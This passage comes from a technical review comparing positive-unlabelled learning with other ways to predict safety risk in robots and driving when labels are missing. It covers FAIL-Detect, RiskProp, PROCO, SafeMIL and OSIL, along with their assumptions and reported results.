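Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, do not require the labelled positives to resemble those the classifier will later be used on. Their methods need two unlabelled sets, one from the same setting as the labelled positives and one from the setting where the classifier will be used, as well as the class prior of each set. Their central assumption is that negatives have the same distribution in both sets.

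One version trains an ordinary PU classifier on the labelled positives and the old unlabelled set, then weights each old example by its estimated probability of being negative. The weighted examples stand in for a sample of negatives. The new positives are whatever remains of the new set once the negatives are subtracted:

$$\pi' p_p'(x) = p_u'(x) - (1-\pi')\,p_n(x),$$

where primes mark the new set. This is PU learning with the roles of the classes reversed, so the new positives need not resemble the old ones at all.

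Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on handwritten digits, with even digits as negatives and odd digits as positives. With representative labels, the non-negative PU loss misclassified 5.5% of the test images. When the labelled positives included only 7s and 9s, its error rose to 35.1%, while their three methods had errors of 7.1% to 9.4%. In a harder test on CIFAR-10, the labelled positives were cats and dogs, the new positives were aeroplanes and cars, and the negatives were deer and horses. The non-negative loss had an error of 47.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, while their methods had errors of 11.2% to 14.9%.

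The methods are sensitive to the two class priors. In the digit test with only 7s and 9s labelled, setting the old prior 20% too high and the new one 20% too low raised the errors from 7–10% to 17–25%. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested the methods when the negatives changed. They trained on spam and legitimate email from 2005 and tested on email from 2007, when the legitimate messages came from a different kind of organisation. Their best method misclassified 25% to 29% of the messages, compared with about 41% for the non-negative loss. A classifier trained on labelled 2007 email misclassified 0.6%.

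The labelled positives must still represent the positives in the *old* set, or the first step needs its own correction. If the old log contains unbalanced loads without labels, for example, the first step treats them as safe, and the second step subtracts them along with the other negatives. The method can therefore recognise a danger that first appears in the new log, but not one that was already in the old log without labels.

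### Whether demonstrations fit these assumptions

For safe demonstrations, $e(x)$ depends on where people choose to go. If a driver always stays two metres from a wall, safe positions one metre away have no chance of being labelled. Distance from the wall affects both the safety of a position and its chance of appearing in a demonstration, so the labelling model cannot easily leave it out. The driver may also react to something the robot does not record, such as a wet floor. Teisseyre and colleagues point out that modelling the labels is then impossible without the missing variable.

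The assumption is more reasonable when something outside the task determines what gets recorded. For example, if demonstrators work mainly by day, the chance of a label might depend only on the light, and a few night-time demonstrations would keep that chance above zero at night.

The assumption that the negative class stays fixed is also hard to defend. When the labelled examples are safe demonstrations, the negatives are unsafe states that a learning policy visits, and their mix changes as the policy learns to avoid some of them. When the labelled examples are recorded violations, the negatives are safe decisions, which change whenever the robot moves to a new building or starts driving faster. The method would then tend to treat new safe behaviour as unsafe, because the old negatives contain nothing like it. The assumption is most plausible when the same robot repeats the same routes and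 a new hazard appears in a small part of the log.

It doesn't suit the flagged runs either. If an engineer used runs that passed the checker as the old set and flagged runs as the new one, the unsafe runs in the old set would be the ones the checker missed, and those in the new set would be the ones it caught.

Neither remedy can replace labels from the region where they are missing. In the robot's log, 1% of decisions are unsafe ones with an unbalanced load. If an engineer tested 300 randomly chosen decisions and followed each one long enough to see a delayed fall, the chance of finding at least one of these unsafe decisions would be about 95%. Similarly, reviewing a random selection of flagged runs would provide false alarms from the right population. Yan and colleagues found that increasing the safe references from 10 to 80 raised average precision from 0.593 to 0.665, even though all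 of those references had passed the checker. They do not report whether a few confirmed false alarms would help more.

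## Other ways to predict risk when labels are missing

Many robot logs don't contain everything PU learning needs. Some recent systems use different data and replace the assumption about π with another one.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a likely failure

Robots that learn by imitation usually train only on successful runs, so the data may contain no failures, labelled or unlabelled. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which monitors such a robot and raises an alarm when its observations look unlike those from successful runs. It requires successful demonstrations for training and more successful runs to set the alarm threshold.

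Xu and colleagues tried several novelty scores. The most consistent one uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into standard Gaussian noise. The output $Z$ looks like such noise when a new observation is familiar but tends to lie far from zero when it is unfamiliar, so the score is the squared length of $Z$, $\|Z\|^2$.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits from past data. FAIL-Detect computes the average score at each time step over some of the calibration runs. It then sets a band above this average so that 95% of the remaining calibration runs stay within it throughout. A new successful run under the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm. The method does not guarantee a limit on how often it misses failures.

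The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and two on a real two-armed robot (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill). Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes correctly classified, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use the best score for each task, which an engineer would not know in advance. A detector with 76% balanced accuracy that raised false alarms on 5% of successes would catch 57% of failures.

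FAIL-Detect replaces π with the assumption that failures happen where successes are rare. When safe is the positive class, a PU score compares the density of safe examples with that of unlabelled ones, whereas a novelty score uses only the density of safe examples. Suppose that green towels appear in one in 1,000 successful runs and one in 1,000 unlabelled runs. A PU predictor would treat green towels as no riskier than average, but a novelty detector would probably raise an alarm.

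Xu and colleagues tested this situation by giving the cleaning robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones. It still succeeded in 52% or 76% of runs, depending on the policy. In changed settings like this, most of the scores flagged too many successful runs, sometimes nearly all of them, when the threshold was set under familiar conditions. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped, but an engineer has to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successes were slow or jerky and arguably deserved an alarm.

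The share of runs that fail also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. With the rates above, if 2% of 1,000 runs fail, the detector catches about 11 failures and raises 49 false alarms, so about 18% of its alarms are correct. If half of the runs fail, 92% are correct.

FAIL-Detect, a novelty detector, is preferable to PU learning when no log contains failures, or when the next failure may be of a kind nobody has recorded. A PU classifier's score is arbitrary in states that appear in neither of its training sets, whereas a novelty detector is likely to raise an alarm. But novelty is a poor measure of risk when the danger is familiar. If the demonstrators habitually reached past a hot pan, a novelty detector would classify that action as normal.

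### Spreading risk back from a collision

Safe Skill Planning's ten-step labelling rule has a sharp cut-off. *RiskProp* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict traffic accidents from dashcam video without choosing a cut-off. It needs videos without accidents and accident videos marked with the moment of collision.

In each accident clip, the collision frame gets the label 1 and the first frame gets the label 0. The frames between them have no labels. Instead, training minimises the difference between the scores of neighbouring frames,

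$$\sum_t (z_{t+1} - z_t)^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the network's raw score for frame $t$, before conversion to a risk $a_t$ between 0 and 1. Each update treats the later score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. The high score at the collision therefore spreads backwards, one frame at a time.

A second term compares pairs of frames from the same clip. If frame $i$ comes before frame $j$, the penalty is

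$$\max(0,\; a_i - a_j + \delta),$$

which discourages the risk from falling as the collision approaches. The small margin δ grows with the time between the frames and with the network's confidence.

Unlike Recovery RL's safety critic, RiskProp passes risk back without a discount, so a network that memorised every accident clip could score nearly all the frames in those clips as high as the collision. Scores for early frames stay low because similar frames appear in the accident-free videos, where every frame is labelled 0. The number of accident-free videos and the weights in the loss therefore affect the scale of the scores, much as π does in PU learning. RiskProp also labels any near miss in an accident-free video as safe, which is the mistake PU learning tries to avoid.

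Zou and colleagues tested RiskProp on CAP, a collection of 11,727 accident videos, and Nexar, which has 1,500 dashcam clips for training. They also trained versions with other labels. The version closest to the ten-step rule treats the last two seconds before a collision as positive. The table gives the AUC over thresholds with at most 10% false alarms, averaged over predictions made about half a second to two seconds ahead.

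| Positive labels | CAP, labels only | CAP, both terms added | Nexar, labels only | Nexar, both terms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision frame | 0.358 | 0.483 | 0.298 | 0.472 |
| Last two seconds | 0.412 | 0.480 | 0.420 | 0.454 |
| From the onset of danger, as marked by a person | 0.441 | 0.484 | 0.388 | 0.479 |

Labelling only the collision gives the worst results without the extra terms, but the choice of labels hardly matters on CAP once those terms are added. A fixed window may therefore still be a reasonable starting point, and Safe Skill Planning might benefit from keeping its ten-step labels and adding a term that links successive decisions. Zou and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

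RiskProp also beat the strongest earlier method, which scored 0.401 on CAP and 0.393 on Nexar. On CAP, its correct alarms came an average of 1.21 seconds before the collision, compared with 1.12 seconds for the baseline that warned earliest. The tests used equal numbers of dangerous and safe clips, so they do not show how many alarms would be false in ordinary driving, where collisions are very rare.

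The assumption that risk keeps rising can fail. A robot may stumble, recover completely and fall a minute later for an unrelated reason. Its risk dropped in between, but the second term penalises a network for predicting the drop. RiskProp is most attractive when the goal is an alarm and there are thousands of recorded collisions with reliable times. A planner would need a different version, because RiskProp scores the camera's view and does not compare possible actions.

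### Safe states that are already doomed

Suppose an operator always stops a robot just before it hits something. The log contains no violations, but in some of its last states the robot could no longer have avoided a collision without the operator's help. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call these states "safe-yet-infeasible". A PU predictor with unsafe decisions as the positive class cannot be trained on this log, because the log has no labelled positives.

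PROCO, a system by Xue and colleagues, gets the missing information from a written description of the safety rule. A language model receives this description and an explanation of what each number in the robot's observations means, then writes a short program that marks a state as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to be more cautious than the rule.

PROCO then checks that the program flags each of 100 known unsafe states and between 10% and 30% of the states in the safe log. If the program fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, the rule forbade coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program flagged 2% of the safe log and the second flagged 40%. The third, which extended the limit to 0.45 metres, met the target.

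This deliberate caution makes doomed states easier to find. Suppose a robot approaches the hazard at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 metres to stop. At a distance of 0.7 metres it is safe but doomed, because only 0.4 metres remain before the true limit. Even if it brakes at once, it crosses the true limit after 0.55 seconds and the extended one after 0.29 seconds. The system therefore has to predict only about half as far ahead. However, the system also treats the robot as doomed at 0.9 metres, where the robot could still stop in time.

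To make the predictions, PROCO trains several models of the robot's motion on the log. It then learns a value for each state and action that satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \max_{s'} \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Here $h(s)$ is positive if the program flags the state and at most zero otherwise, and γ is a discount factor close to 1. The maximum over $s'$ takes the worst of the next states that the models predict, and the minimum over $a'$ assumes that the robot then makes the best choice available. If $Q$ is positive for every action, the state is doomed. This definition specifies whose later actions the predicted risk refers to, which Safe Skill Planning leaves open.

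Xue and colleagues added PROCO to existing methods that learn a policy from a log, and tested them on 17 simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks. Policies trained with one of these methods, FISOR, met the safety limit on 15 of the tasks with PROCO and on none without it. Adding PROCO lowered FISOR's average cost from 10.70 to 0.60, where the limit is 1. These costs are divided by ten, so the limit appears to allow up to ten violating time steps per episode.

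Much of this safety came from doing less. Average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and was below 0.10 on nine tasks, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the log. Copying the log had a reward of 0.36, but its average cost of 4.44 was unsafe.

The ablations indicate that several parts of PROCO contribute. The average cost was 1.27 without the motion models, 1.51 without the request for extra caution and 1.45 without the checks on the program. PROCO simulates only one step beyond each logged state, and the equation for $Q$ propagates the danger to earlier states. When Xue and colleagues extended the simulated runs to five steps, the average cost rose to 4.41. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where motion is harder to predict.

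They also checked PROCO's predictor directly, which Zhang and Guo did not do for Safe Skill Planning. They compared its predictions with those of a FISOR model trained on many unsafe examples. PROCO classified almost no states as safe when the FISOR model classified them as certain to lead to a safety violation.

The 10% to 30% target replaces π. It is a guess about how much of a safe log lies close to danger, much like Peng and Billard's guess that 80% of an unconstrained policy's states were forbidden. Testing on the 100 unsafe states gives some protection against a program that is too lenient. In a walking task, a program with a 5% safety margin below the speed limit caught only 98 of them, because the robot's recorded speed was its speed at the end of each step. The accepted program used a 15% margin. If the 100 states are a random sample, a program that catches all of them could still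 miss about 3% of unsafe states.

PROCO is a better choice than PU learning when the data contain almost no violations and someone can state the rule using quantities the robot measures. It cannot help if the rule depends on something the robot does not observe. It also does not work on camera images, because current vision-language models are too inaccurate or too expensive to judge every state.

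### Finding the steps at fault in a bad run

Sometimes people can recognise a bad run but cannot say which step made it bad. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses 50 runs that broke a safety rule and 200 unlabelled runs that mix good and bad ones. This is the kind of data PU learning uses, with unsafe runs as the positive class, but SafeMIL does not use a PU loss.

Instead, it uses multiple-instance learning, which trains on labels for groups of examples. SafeMIL draws one bag of $K$ runs from the bad set and another from the unlabelled set. In practice it uses bags of 128 short pieces, each five or ten steps long. A network gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag is the average total cost of its pieces, with later steps discounted slightly. Training minimises

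$$-\log \sigma\big(\text{Score}(B_{\text{bad}}) - \text{Score}(B_{\text{unlabelled}})\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, so it pushes the bad bag's score above the unlabelled bag's. Steps that are equally common in both sets cancel out, and the cost falls on steps that are more common in bad runs.

Burnwal and colleagues argue that large bags make π, the share of bad runs in the unlabelled set, unimportant. A bag of K unlabelled runs contains at least one good run with probability $1-\pi^K$. Even at π = 0.95, this is 99.9% for a bag of 128, compared with 34% for a bag of eight. They also assume that all bad runs have similar costs, so a single good run is enough to put the unlabelled bag and a bag of bad runs in the right order.

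In practice, bad runs vary in cost, and this variation can hide the effect of a single good run in a bag. In one of the navigation tasks, good runs have an average cost of 12 and bad ones 255, so one good run in a bag of 128 would lower the bag's average by about 2. If the costs of bad runs had a standard deviation of 50, the averages of two such bags of bad runs would typically differ by about 6 by chance. The method's success therefore depends more on the unlabelled set having a clearly lower average cost than on each bag containing a good run. This is consistent with the experiments on bag size, in which larger bags helped a simulated swimming robot, but even bags of one run worked well in a navigation task.

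SafeMIL does not need π for training, but its loss still implies a cut-off. For very large bags of equally long pieces, and without discounting, the difference in scores is proportional to

$$\int \big(p_p(x) - p_u(x)\big)\,\hat c(x)\,dx,$$

where $\hat c(x)$ is the cost of step $x$, and $p_p$ and $p_u$ are the densities of steps in the bad and unlabelled sets. A flexible network maximises this by setting the cost to 1 wherever $p_p$ exceeds $p_u$ and to 0 elsewhere. In terms of the ideal PU score, $\pi p_p/p_u$, the cut-off is π itself. Every step that is riskier than the log's average gets the full cost. In the earlier example with regions A and B, where the density ratios are 5 and 2, both regions would get a cost of 1, although A is 2.5 times as risky. Finite bags and limited training soften this effect, but nothing in the loss makes the cost a calibrated probability.

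The learned cost can also penalize harmless behaviour that is common in the bad runs. If most of those runs took place at night, it would treat driving at night as dangerous. A PU loss would have the same problem, because it uses the same density ratio.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) drops the division into good and bad runs and lets the unlabelled runs have any level of cost. It assumes only that the bad runs have a higher average cost. OSIL compares single pieces of runs instead of bags, and adds a term that gives nearby steps similar internal representations. It also trains a critic to add up future costs, so the policy can avoid an action that looks harmless now but leads to high-cost steps later. SafeMIL has no such critic and copies runs more strongly when their estimated cost is low.

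Across six simulated tasks, OSIL's costs were lower than the best baseline's by a factor of nearly 2.8. In one navigation task, it still beat the baselines with only five bad runs, or when 20% of the supposedly bad runs were ordinary ones, though its performance declined as the data got worse. When Burnwal and colleagues used bad runs that had low rewards as well as high costs, neither OSIL nor any baseline learned a safe policy. Those runs covered too little of the dangerous behaviour that occurred in otherwise successful runs.

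These methods are useful when people can reject whole runs but can't define a labelling window, and when the goal is to steer a policy away from bad behaviour rather than to trigger an alarm at a fixed risk level.

### A PU discriminator as a baseline

None of these papers compares the accuracy of its method's predictions with that of a PU risk predictor. FAIL-Detect, RiskProp and PROCO have no PU baseline. SafeMIL and OSIL include a version of discriminator-weighted cloning that trains the discriminator on bad and unlabelled runs with a PU loss. That discriminator is a kind of risk predictor, but both papers evaluate only the policy trained with it.

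The table gives the SafeMIL results as the average cost above that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Lower is better, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Task | SafeMIL | PU discriminator | Copying all unlabelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 1.2 ± 1.4 | 18.9 ± 9.9 | 14.7 ± 4.4 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.2 ± 3.1 | 118.4 ± 31.6 | 89.8 ± 27.1 |
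| Ant, speed limit | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 44.6 ± 6.0 | 38.5 ± 6.3 |
| Circling inside boundaries | 39.2 ± 6.4 | 84.7 ± 7.8 | 83.4 ± 8.8 |
| Reaching goals | 5.6 ± 1.8 | 15.1 ± 2.6 | 10.3 ± 1.8 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.3 ± 2.5 | −15.4 ± 6.4 | −10.7 ± 10.8 |

SafeMIL has a lower cost than the PU version on five of the six tasks. More surprisingly, the PU version does no better on those five tasks than copying everything, which makes no use of the bad runs. A working discriminator should have reduced the influence of at least some bad behaviour, so this one probably trained poorly.

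The gap between SafeMIL and the PU version more likely comes from how the two methods learn their scores than from how the policy uses them. The PU version weights each step by one minus its risk score. When Burnwal and colleagues weighted steps by one minus SafeMIL's cost on the swimming and goal-reaching tasks, SafeMIL did about as well as before. The published PU loss has no floor, so a network can overfit the 50 bad runs. Burnwal and colleagues also set π to 0.5 on all six tasks and do not report the true share of bad runs. The results are therefore evidence against this baseline, but they do not show how well a non-negative PU loss with a well-chosen π would do.

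The other systems' published scores also can't be used to rank them against PU learning, because the scores measure different things. FAIL-Detect's 76% is for whole runs that fail at a task, RiskProp's AUC is for video clips, and PROCO's results are the costs of policies.

A direct test would be easy for SafeMIL and OSIL because their benchmark records the true cost of every step. Burnwal and colleagues removed these costs before training but used them to check OSIL's estimated totals for whole runs, which matched well on three tasks and partly on the other three. Scoring a PU predictor on the same steps, with several values of π, would show whether it identifies risky decisions less accurately or whether the baseline was badly set up.
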